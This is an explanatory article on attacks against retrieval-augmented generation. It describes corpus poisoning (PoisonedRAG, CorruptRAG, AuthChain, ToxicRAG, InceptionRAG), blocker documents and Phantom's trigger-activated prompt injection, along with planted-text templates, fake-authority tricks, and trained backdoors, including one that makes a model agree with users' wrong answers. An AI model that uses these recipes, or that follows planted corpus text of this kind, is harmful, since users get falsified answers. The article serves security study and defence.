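# Poisoned retrieval corpora and backdoored retrievers in retrieval-augmented generation

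## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what a backdoor is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. A language model on its own stores its knowledge in its weights. It cannot easily expand or revise that knowledge, and it gives no source for what it writes. The index stores knowledge as plain text, which an operator can read, correct or replace with a newer edition. Changing the text changes the answers without retraining the model. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all use RAG.

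The same convenience also helps attackers. Someone who can change the text, or the model that searches it, may be able to change the answers without changing the language model.

A RAG system has three parts. The retrieval corpus, which many papers call the knowledge base, is the collection of texts that the system searches. The retriever is the model that ranks those texts by relevance to a question. The generator is the language model that writes the answer.

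### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects documents, such as encyclopedia articles, news or a company's internal files, and cuts them into passages. The retriever then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in space. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used. They cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each, put the article's title in front of each passage, and encoded the result as a vector of 768 numbers. Encoding took about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and building the index, a data structure for fast search among vectors, took another 8.5 hours on one server.

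When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector of the same length as the passage vectors and finds the k passages whose vectors are closest to it. These passages are called the top-k, and k is a small number that the operator picks. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to five or ten. The software puts the passages into the prompt next to the question, and the generator writes its answer from both.

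Details vary. Lewis and colleagues gave their generator one passage at a time and combined the resulting predictions, weighting each by how well its passage had matched. The later systems that concern attackers mostly put all k passages into a single prompt. Many also rerank: a slower model compares the question with each of a few dozen candidates and sorts them again. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the current pipeline as six stages:

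1. external sources
2. ingestion and indexing
3. retrieval and reranking
4. assembly of the prompt
5. generation
6. delivery of the response

In all of these designs, the generator receives only the retrieved passages, perhaps five out of 21 million. A planted document, meaning a text that an attacker has placed in the corpus, can affect an answer only if it ranks high enough to be retrieved. It may then make up a fifth of the retrieved text.

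### The similarity score and the top-k rule

Karpukhin and colleagues used one encoder for questions, $E_Q$, and another for passages, $E_P$. The score of a passage $p$ for a question $q$ is the dot product of their two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

$$s(q,p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)$$

The top-k rule then takes the k passages in the corpus $C$ with the highest scores:

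$$R_k(q) = \text{the } k \text{ passages } p \in C \text{ with the largest } s(q,p)$$

The formula uses separate encoders so that the passage vectors don't depend on the question and the operator can compute all 21 million in advance. A reranker processes the question and passage together, so it must run after the question arrives and can only handle a short list.

This kind of retrieval is called dense. Unlike keyword search, it can match a question to a passage that expresses the same idea in different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is answered by a passage about the "villain" Sauron. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4 percent of questions, compared with 59.1 percent for BM25, the standard keyword method.

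A two-dimensional example shows how scoring works. Every vector in it has length one, so the dot product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, and the highest possible score is 1.0. The question's vector is (0.6, 0.8), and k is two.

| Passage | Vector | Score | Rank before planting | Rank after planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 | 1 | 2 |
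| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Planted | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.0 | – | 1 |

Before the attack, the generator receives A and C. Afterwards, it receives the planted passage and A. C is unedited and still scores 0.8, but it is no longer in the top two. Any planted passage scoring above 0.8 would have displaced C, even if the corpus had held a million more passages scoring below 0.8. An attacker has to beat the k-th best score for the question, and a larger corpus raises that score only if it contains better matches.

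The toy case is easier than a real attack because the attacker can simply pick a point. In practice, the attacker has to write a text whose vector is close to the question's. Copying the question would produce a very close vector, but a passage that contains only the question gives the generator no false answer to repeat. A planted document therefore has to rank high and also mislead, and *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 attack, designs its planted texts to meet both requirements.

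### How a dense retriever learns what matches

The vectors are useful only because training has arranged them. The training data consist of questions, each paired with a passage that answers it (the positive) and some passages that do not (the negatives). The usual objective is a contrastive loss. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, gives it in its common form, InfoNCE:

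$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p_j^-)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the positive's share of the total, and the loss falls towards zero as that share approaches one. Each training step moves the question's vector and the matching passage's vector closer together and pushes the negatives away. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the negatives closest to the question. Karpukhin and colleagues used the same formula without a temperature, which is equivalent to setting $\tau$ to one.

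Datasets usually supply the positives, but whoever trains the retriever has to choose the negatives, and the choice matters a good deal. One method that needs little extra computation is to reuse passages already in the training batch. With 128 questions in a batch, the passages that answer the other 127 serve as negatives for each one. Most of these are easy to rule out, such as a passage on volcanoes for a question about a film. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argued mathematically in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* that such easy negatives produce almost no gradient, the signal used to adjust the model's weights. In a corpus of millions, a random batch will almost never contain an informative negative.

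The remedy is to use hard negatives, which are passages that look like good matches for the question but are wrong. In the toy example, suppose A is the right passage, and B and C are negatives with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. Training pushes each negative's score down in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the score and $\tau$ is the temperature. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a family of retrieval models, uses a temperature of 0.02. At that temperature, the push on C is $e^{(0.8-0.6)/0.02} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the push on B, so of the two negatives, the retriever learns almost entirely from C.

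Karpukhin and colleagues used BM25 to find hard negatives, passages that shared many words with the question but did not contain the answer. Adding one such passage per question raised the share of development questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8 to 65.8 percent. Xiong and colleagues instead took negatives from the top results of the retriever they were training, and periodically re-encoded the corpus to keep those results current. This raised top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions from 78.4 to 81.9 percent.

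The practice is still standard, with refinements. A "wrong" passage may be a correct one that nobody labelled. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which presents a set of retrieval models for page images, therefore uses as negatives only candidates that score below 95 percent of the positive's score. In the toy case the cutoff is 0.912, so C would still qualify.

The loss rewards the retriever for using any feature that matching pairs share and the negatives lack, including one an attacker added. It does not depend on whether a passage is true. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) exploited this by adding grammatical mistakes to some training questions and to the passages that answered them, so that the retriever learned to treat mistakes in both as a sign of a match.

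### Training-data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

That attack is a case of training-data poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by corrupting the data used to train its weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this "data poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), and applies the term when the adversary controls part of the training data. Some poisoning just makes a model worse at everything, and an operator who monitors accuracy will usually notice.

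A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which makes it hard to notice. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a visual mark or some broader pattern. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data. An attacker who controls the model can also alter its weights directly and then offer it for download.

The classic example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a detector that sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues copied training pictures, drew a small sticker onto the sign in each copy, changed the label on the stickered stop signs to "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and copies together. They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as stickers. The resulting networks classified 90 to 94 percent of stickered stop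 signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 87 to 90 percent, against 90 percent for a network trained only on unaltered pictures, so a buyer who tested the model on clean pictures would have had little reason to reject it. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95 percent confidence.

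They also retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on Swedish signs, as a user might after downloading it for another purpose. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9 percent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 percent on signs with stickers, so part of the backdoor had survived. Many RAG builders are in much the same position as that user because they download a retriever that someone else trained.

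Language models can carry the same kind of backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar added a short, odd phrase at the front and changed the target response to agree with the user. After training, adding the phrase made the models agree with users instead of correcting them.

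A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. The attacker must either supply the trigger or choose one that users will produce on their own, as Long and colleagues did with grammatical mistakes. The trigger must also be rare enough in normal use that the odd behaviour does not reveal the backdoor.

### What an attacker can alter, know and count as success

An attacker can target the corpus, the retriever or the generator of a RAG system. Retrieval poisoning plants documents in the corpus without changing any model weights, and it can take effect as soon as the operator has indexed the new text. Altering the retriever changes which passages the generator receives, while altering the generator changes what it does with them. Most research has focused on the corpus. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 describe attacks that begin by inserting content before retrieval.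 Planted text can contain false claims or commands for the generator to follow. Planting such commands is called indirect prompt injection.

Papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has access to the internals of the model under attack, and a black-box attacker does not. NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and allows a black-box attacker to send queries. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters and "black-box" for one who can neither see those parameters nor query the retriever. Neither attacker can read the corpus or query the generator. The white-box case is plausible because many retrievers are public. For example, ChatRTX, a RAG product from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses a retriever by default that anybody can download.

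The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system does what the attacker wanted. If the attacker picks $M$ questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ and a desired answer $R_i$ for each, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer to } Q_i = R_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts one for a match and zero otherwise. For a backdoored model the sum runs over inputs that contain the trigger, and researchers report clean accuracy beside it, the share of ordinary inputs that the model still handles correctly. Khilar's working backdoors had success rates near 100 percent, with clean accuracy at about 88 percent, where it had been before.

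Attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable, because the papers define success differently. Zou and colleagues count a success when the generator gives the attacker's answer. Long and colleagues study the retriever alone, so they count a success when the attacker's passage reaches the top-k, regardless of what a generator would then produce.

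## Planted documents that change the answer to one question

A planted document can affect an answer only if the retriever ranks it in the top k. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who knows a retriever's weights can get passages into the top k for most of the questions in a dataset at once, including questions the attacker has never seen. These passages did not control what a generator would then write. A year later, *PoisonedRAG* added that control by aiming each text at one question instead of many.

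### Passages that match almost any question

Zhong and colleagues took $n$ training questions and searched for the passage with the highest average similarity to all of them. The dot product is linear, so this average equals the dot product between the passage's vector and the average question vector, $\bar{v}$:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E_Q(q_j), \qquad a = \arg\max_{p}\ \bar{v} \cdot E_P(p)$$

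The search is therefore for a text $a$ that lies in the direction of a typical question.

Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so the attacker cannot move a passage gradually in that direction. Zhong and colleagues started with an ordinary passage and picked one of its 50 tokens at random. They used the retriever's gradient to estimate which replacement from the vocabulary would raise the average most, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The estimate comes from an older technique called HotFlip and takes much less computation than encoding the passage again with every possible replacement. To cover more questions, they grouped similar training questions into clusters and built one passage per cluster.

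The attack counted as a success when at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results. Against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled question–passage pairs, a single passage succeeded on 84.2 percent of unseen Natural Questions queries. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs were much more resistant. Against Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, one passage succeeded on none of the questions, and 50 passages succeeded on 18.8 percent. With 500 passages, though, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every single-vector retriever in the comparison.

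Fifty of the passages, optimised against Contriever on Natural Questions, also worked on a different subject, reaching the top 20 for 94.1 percent of questions in a financial dataset. They rarely worked on other retrievers. Success fell below 0.5 percent even when Zhong and colleagues tested them on a fine-tuned version of Contriever, and BM25 never retrieved them. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) states that the attack also assumes access to a complete training set of queries.

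In a case study, Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed false slogan about chemtrails and optimised only the tokens after it. One such passage reached the top 20 for 11.7 percent of questions; with ten passages, the figure was 59.6 percent. The slogan would be visible in a list of search results, but a RAG system shows users the generator's answer instead, and a slogan about chemtrails does not answer questions on other subjects. When Zou and colleagues later ran the optimised passages against a full RAG system, they made up 99 percent of the retrieved texts on Natural Questions, but the generator gave the attacker's answer only 1 percent of the time.

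### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

In *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker plants several texts for each target question and tries to make the attack success rate as high as possible. That rate depends on the honest texts in the corpus and on the generator's replies. The attacker can see neither, and so cannot compute the rate, let alone optimise it. Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions that the attacker can work on one text at a time:

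- **Retrieval condition:** the planted text must be similar enough to the target question to enter its top-k.
- **Generation condition:** a language model that receives the planted text alone as context must give the target answer.

The generation condition is easy to check because it concerns the planted text alone, which the attacker can try on any language model. But the condition is weaker than what the attack needs, because a real system usually retrieves the text alongside others, some of them correct. Zou and colleagues assumed only that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

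The two conditions can pull against each other. A bare copy of the question meets only the first, and a well-written false paragraph may persuade the generator and still rank below honest passages. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text $P$ from two parts joined end to end:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

where $I$ carries the false claim and $S$ attracts the retriever.

They made $I$ first. In their example, the target question is who runs OpenAI, and the false answer is Tim Cook, the Apple executive. They asked GPT-4 for a text of about 30 words that would lead a reader to that answer, and it produced a news-style paragraph about a surprise change of leadership in 2024. They then gave the paragraph to the model as context and asked the question. If the model did not give the false answer, they generated another paragraph, up to a limit of 50. They needed between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts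 on average, depending on the dataset.

How the attacker makes $S$ depends on what they know. A black-box attacker uses the question itself as $S$, because no other text is likely to be closer to the question, and placing it before the paragraph does not change the false claim. The finished text about OpenAI looks like an FAQ entry.

A white-box attacker starts from the question and then optimises it against the retriever:

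$$S = \arg\max_{S'} \text{Sim}\big(E_Q(Q),\ E_P(S' \oplus I)\big)$$

Zou and colleagues used HotFlip here too, but to tune the opening to match one question, with $I$ attached. This took about 26 seconds per text, while copying the question took almost no time. It also turned the opening into a jumble of words and fragments that a human reader would find odd, so the attacker with more knowledge produces more conspicuous text than one who just copies the question.

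### What PoisonedRAG achieved

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three question-answering datasets. The corpus for Natural Questions held 2,681,468 clean texts, HotpotQA's held 5,233,329, and MS-MARCO's, drawn from the web, held 8,841,823. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one passage. The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset, had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. Contriever retrieved the top five texts for each question. The eight generators were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna.

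With PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97 percent of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99 percent from HotpotQA and 91 percent from MS-MARCO. Across all eight generators, its success rate ranged from 88 to 99 percent. PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer more often than it had given the correct one without an attack, when it answered 70 to 83 percent of the questions correctly. The white-box version got slightly more planted texts retrieved but did not consistently change more answers. Zou and colleagues suspect that its optimisation slightly damages the meaning of the planted text, and that stating the question clearly in that text helps the generator as well as the retriever.

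These generators all date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of how a late-2026 model would treat the same texts. The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success, because it counted any response that contained the false answer. In one counted response, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers read the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 percent.

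The attack changed none of the answers to 1,000 non-target questions, and the system retrieved a planted text for only 0.3 percent of them in the black-box setting. An operator who tested the system on a random sample of questions would probably see nothing wrong.

The baselines show what each half of a planted text contributes. Each baseline also used five planted texts per question, with PaLM 2 as the generator. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted.

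| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| False text alone | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 62% (73%) | 93% (99%) | 71% (75%) |
| Question plus false text (PoisonedRAG, black-box) | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

On Natural Questions, planted documents containing only the target question took every retrieval slot but changed only 3 percent of the answers. Documents containing only the false text took about half the slots and changed 69 percent. Documents that combined the two changed 97 percent. The instruction baseline, a command to output the false answer, changed 62 percent, even though it names the target question, which helps somewhat with retrieval.

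HotpotQA is the exception, where the false text alone scored 100 percent because it filled 99 percent of the slots. HotpotQA questions tend to contain several specific names, and a false answer probably has to repeat enough of them that it ranks well anyway. Both conditions still apply, but the attacker doesn't need a separate piece of text to get the false text retrieved.

### When honest texts remain in view

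The planted texts filled 96 percent of the retrieval slots on Natural Questions, so the generator rarely received any other text. The reported attack success rate therefore mostly measures whether a language model repeats a claim when all the retrieved texts support it, as RAG systems are designed to do.

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted, which is a harder test. These are the black-box success rates:

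| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text made up a fifth of the context but changed about half the answers, still well below 97 percent. In one failed attack, the planted texts credited the carol "What Child Is This?" to John Newton, but a genuine passage naming William Chatterton Dix also reached the top five, and GPT-4 answered with Dix. In another, the planted text included the correct answer. It said that an ion "typically known as" acetate now had a different name, and GPT-3.5 answered with acetate.

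Five planted texts per question are a tiny part of a corpus of millions but a large part of the top five retrieved. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting this many gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. They ran 50 Natural Questions queries through an unpoisoned system and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts in the top five, so five planted texts would outnumber the genuine ones. Planting that many also takes more effort and makes the attack easier for the operator to detect. Later research has largely focused on how a single planted text can change the answer when it is outnumbered.

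### One text against several

Zhang and colleagues proposed CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a text giving the generator a reason to discount the honest passages, even when there are four of them alongside it. The planted text opens with the question, as in *PoisonedRAG*. It then names the correct answer, says that this answer is wrong and comes from many outdated sources, and says that the latest data support the false one. The attacker has to know the correct answer in advance, but can usually get it by asking the system.

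One version uses this wording as a fixed template. A second has a language model rewrite the template as a natural passage of about 30 words, so that the false claim also affects answers to related questions. For example, a template that answers "What century do we live in?" with the nineteenth does not change the system's reply to "Are we living in the 19th century?", but the rewritten passage is meant to change that reply too.

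With one planted text per question and GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the template succeeded on 97 percent of Natural Questions targets, the rewritten version on 95 percent, and *PoisonedRAG* on 69 percent. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, the template's success rates ranged from 84 to 98 percent and those of black-box *PoisonedRAG* from 52 to 83 percent. A planted instruction also beat black-box *PoisonedRAG* in all twelve of these comparisons, although *PoisonedRAG* had clearly done better on Natural Questions when each attack used five texts. Part of *PoisonedRAG*'s strength seems to have come from planting several texts, since a plain false paragraph gives the generator no reason to favor it over the genuine texts retrieved with it.

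*One Shot Dominance* (2025) names three obstacles for a lone text. Generators tend to follow an answer that several documents repeat, they favour answers that match what they learned in training, and a question pasted in front of a paragraph looks unnatural. AuthChain, the attack it presents, has a part for each:

1. A language model works out what the question is after, which people and things it mentions, and how they are related.
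2. It writes a passage that gives the false answer in those terms.
3. Another model checks that every entity and every relation from the question appears, and sends the passage back for revision if something is missing. On average this takes 1.3 rounds.
4. A last step adds an endorsement from a fitting institution and a recent date.

The passage then covers all of a complicated question, while each genuine passage may cover only part of it. Because it matches the question without copying it, the user's exact wording matters little. With GPT-4, the success rate on Natural Questions went from 75 to 74 percent when the researchers paraphrased the questions. Across six generators, one AuthChain text had an average success rate of 87.0 percent on HotpotQA, 81.5 percent on MS-MARCO and 77.8 percent on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, the average was about 73 percent without the endorsement and about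 77 percent without the chain of evidence.

The most telling experiment in *One Shot Dominance* measures the effect of adding claims of official backing to planted documents. For 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, the researchers took genuine documents, swapped in a false answer, and mixed them with correct documents. When half the documents were correct, adding the claims raised the attack's average success rate across three GPT models from 32 to 61 percent. When three-quarters were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer in 2.5 percent of cases without the claims and 46.1 percent with them. The planted documents were otherwise ordinary prose with one fact changed, so this is good evidence that those models gave a lot of weight to claims of official backing that they could not check.

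AuthChain is less effective in longer conversations. After three rounds of related dialogue, its success rate with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA fell from 90 to 61 percent, perhaps because the earlier turns supported the correct answer. Its success rate also falls when the system makes the generator weigh its sources more cautiously.

Like CorruptRAG, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) plants text saying that the old answer is out of date, but it also invents events to explain why. In the running example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted text says that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise, who is the correct answer. It then says that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error, and that several film archives now attribute the role to Hugh Grant. By default, the method asks for a text of at most 220 words with up to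 15 supposed authorities. It then separately checks whether a language model gives the false answer after reading the text, and revises the text if the model does not.

Lu and colleagues gave every attack one text per question and ran them all against four small generators, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The ranges cover the four models:

| Attack, one text per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
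|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The attacks' ranking is more informative than their absolute scores, but it is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues indexed only part of each corpus. For Natural Questions, they used just 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, so almost half of the passages the retriever could find were planted. HotpotQA had 200 clean passages. MS-MARCO had 9,139, making it the least artificial of the three, and there ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack shrank to between 0 and 4 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not all have been tested on the same questions.

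The MS-MARCO results suggest that ToxicRAG's weakness is retrieval. Its planted texts have no separate part to get them retrieved, whereas *PoisonedRAG* copied the question for this purpose. A ToxicRAG text reached the top five for only 66 percent of the questions, against 83 percent for either version of CorruptRAG. Yet ToxicRAG changed 61 to 63 percent of the answers. If all of those changes came from questions where a planted text was retrieved, the attack succeeded on more than nine in ten of those questions.

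### Documents that block an answer

An attacker may only want to stop the system from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) introduces the blocker document, a single planted text that makes a RAG system refuse to answer a particular question. The retrieval condition stays the same, but the generation condition is now that the text causes a refusal instead of a chosen claim.

These systems already decline to answer some questions. Zou and colleagues, for instance, instructed the generator to say "I don't know" when the retrieved texts held no answer. An attacker who wants to hide a fact may need only to trigger that reply, since the user has no false statement to check and may conclude that the corpus lacks the information.

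*Machine Against the RAG* compares several ways of making blockers. Its new method is a black-box optimisation that repeatedly queries the target system and adjusts the text according to the replies. This requires no access to either model's weights, but it takes many queries, which many real systems would limit, while the attacker in *PoisonedRAG* never queries the system. The resulting documents are also easy to detect. Each blocker tested works on only one question and its paraphrases, and the paper leaves open whether one blocker could prevent answers to a whole class of questions. It also leaves open whether an attacker could write a natural-looking blocker that contains no instructions.

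### Claims split across several texts

All the attacks that give a false answer have so far put the whole false claim in one place, where a filter or a careful reader could find it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, divide the claim between two texts and leave the generator to put it together. Suppose the attacker wants the system to say that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, which France won. One planted text says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games. The other says that the winner of the 2016 Games and the winner of the 2018 World Cup were the same team. Neither text states the target answer, but it follows from the two together:

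$$(e_{\text{target}} \equiv e_{\text{proxy}}) \land (\text{Value}(e_{\text{proxy}}) = a^*) \implies \text{Value}(e_{\text{target}}) = a^*$$

Here $e_{\text{target}}$ is the thing the user asks about, $e_{\text{proxy}}$ is the stand-in, and $a^*$ is the false answer. The attack works only if both texts reach the top-k, so Zhang and colleagues put the question in a subject line at the start of each text and its keywords in tags at the end.

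With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator and two planted texts among ten retrieved, the attack succeeded on 88.0 percent of Natural Questions targets and 90.3 percent of HotpotQA targets. Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models, which generally reason better, were more vulnerable. If that holds up, better generators alone will not solve the problem, because the attack relies on a useful ability of generators, combining facts from different passages.

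However, it is hard to say how much of the success comes from reasoning, because each text also carries an optimised ending. One type of ending presents the text as verified. The other pushes the generator to make the connection, which comes close to an instruction. To find good endings, the attacker has to query the system and watch its replies, using up to 25 queries for a question whose answer is hard to change.

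Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, spread a false claim more thinly, across five planted passages for each question. Each passage is about 120 words long, is written in a neutral reference style, and contains only 19 to 29 words of misleading material. None mentions the correct answer. One gives selected details that make the false answer plausible, one links the question to ideas associated with that answer, and one blurs the difference between the right and wrong answers. Another treats the false answer as background knowledge, and the last states it briefly.

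Pereira and colleagues ran this attack in 108 configurations, combining two datasets, three types of retriever, three values of k, three arrangements of databases and two generators. They used regression to estimate how each choice affected the attack success rate. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. With *PoisonedRAG*, a larger k eventually helps the defender, because once all the planted texts have been retrieved, any further texts are clean ones. In this attack, a small k helps the defender by keeping the five fragments from being retrieved together. Adding a second, clean database lowered the success rate by about 8 points, and poisoning the second database too raised it by about 11. Using a retriever that follows links between documents lowered it by about 6.

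These differences are between configurations, so they don't show whether the attack beats a single well-written text. The evidence that the attack is harder to notice is also weaker than it looks. Pereira and colleagues scored each planted document with their own measure, which rated most of the text as normal, far more than with a direct attack. But the measure adds the most points for a sentence that states the false claim outright, and the attack works by keeping such sentences rare, so a low score was almost guaranteed. A detector that compared the retrieved passages with one another might do better.

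## Planted documents that act only when a trigger appears

The attacks so far fit a planted document to one question, which the attacker has to know or guess. Zhong and colleagues' passages went to the other extreme and surfaced for almost any question. An attacker can also tie a document to a word, such as a company's name. The retriever then returns the document for questions that mention the company, whatever else they ask, and for no others. To a user the system seems to have a backdoor, though some would dispute the name, because nobody has changed any model's weights. (Other attacks do train a trigger into the retriever's weights.)

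Adding a trigger word to a question moves the question's vector. If the word moves many different questions in about the same direction, a planted document far enough in that direction can score high for all of them but low for the same questions without the word.

### How Phantom ties a document to a word

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, built an attack of this kind that needs only one planted document. Its triggers are natural, meaning words that people already use in their questions, such as the names of brands and celebrities. The document has three parts, joined end to end:

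$$p = s_{\text{ret}} \oplus s_{\text{gen}} \oplus s_{\text{cmd}}$$

The retriever string $s_{\text{ret}}$ gets the document into the top-k when the question contains the trigger. The command $s_{\text{cmd}}$ states in plain language what the attacker wants the generator to do. The generator string $s_{\text{gen}}$ makes the generator more likely to follow the command, and the attacker can leave it out if the command works without it. All three must fit into one passage, since otherwise the software that splits documents might separate the command from the retriever string.

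*PoisonedRAG* used a false paragraph that answers one question. A Phantom document has to work for every question about, say, Netflix, so it contains a command instead. Phantom is therefore a form of indirect prompt injection in which the generator receives the instructions only when the trigger appears.

To make the retriever string, the attacker collects $n$ ordinary questions that lack the trigger and makes a copy of each with the trigger $t$ added. The questions need not have anything in common. The attacker then searches for the text with the lowest retrieval loss:

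$$L_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[s(q_j,\,p) - s(q_j \oplus t,\,p)\big]$$

Each term is the document's similarity to a question without the trigger, minus its similarity to the same question with the trigger. The search uses HotFlip, as in Zhong and colleagues' work. It runs before the generator string exists, so at this stage $p$ contains only the retriever string and the command.

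Suppose the trigger is "Xbox" and there are two questions, one about flights to Rome and one about plumbers' fees. The table gives invented similarities for two candidate documents.

| Candidate | Rome | Rome + Xbox | Plumber | Plumber + Xbox | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | ½ [(0.30 − 0.80) + (0.20 − 0.90)] = −0.60 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | ½ [(0.85 − 0.90) + (0.75 − 0.80)] = −0.05 |

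If a document needs a score above 0.70 to enter the top-k, the retriever returns A only when the question mentions Xbox, but it returns B every time. B resembles one of Zhong and colleagues' passages. Its loss is far worse than A's, even though it scores well on both triggered questions.

The loss leaves out the top-k cutoff, however, so a low loss makes retrieval more likely but does not guarantee it. A document that scored 0.05 on both plain questions and 0.65 on both triggered ones would also have a loss of −0.60, but the retriever would never return it.

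When similarity is a dot product, the formula simplifies:

$$L_{\text{ret}} = -\,\bar{d}\cdot E_P(p), \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[E_Q(q_j \oplus t) - E_Q(q_j)\big]$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average shift that the trigger causes in a question's vector. Phantom looks for a text whose vector points along $\bar{d}$, whereas Zhong and colleagues used the direction of the average question vector.

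A dot product also grows with the length of the passage's vector, so a longer vector pointing in the right direction lowers the loss further. Cosine similarity ignores length, so only the vector's direction would matter.

### Why repeating the trigger fails

Chaudhari and colleagues filled documents with the trigger word, using Xbox, LeBron James and Netflix as triggers, but none reached the top five. They explain that a well-trained retriever matches the overall meaning of a question rather than the presence of a single word. Copying worked for *PoisonedRAG* because the attacker had the whole question to copy. A trigger is only part of a question, and legitimate passages about Xbox presumably match both the brand name and whatever the user wants to know about it.

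The optimised text also has to be long enough. With Xbox as the trigger and Contriever as the retriever, a retriever string of 32 tokens failed to get the document into the top five for 82.3 percent of questions. At 128 tokens it failed for 4 percent, and at 256 it never failed.

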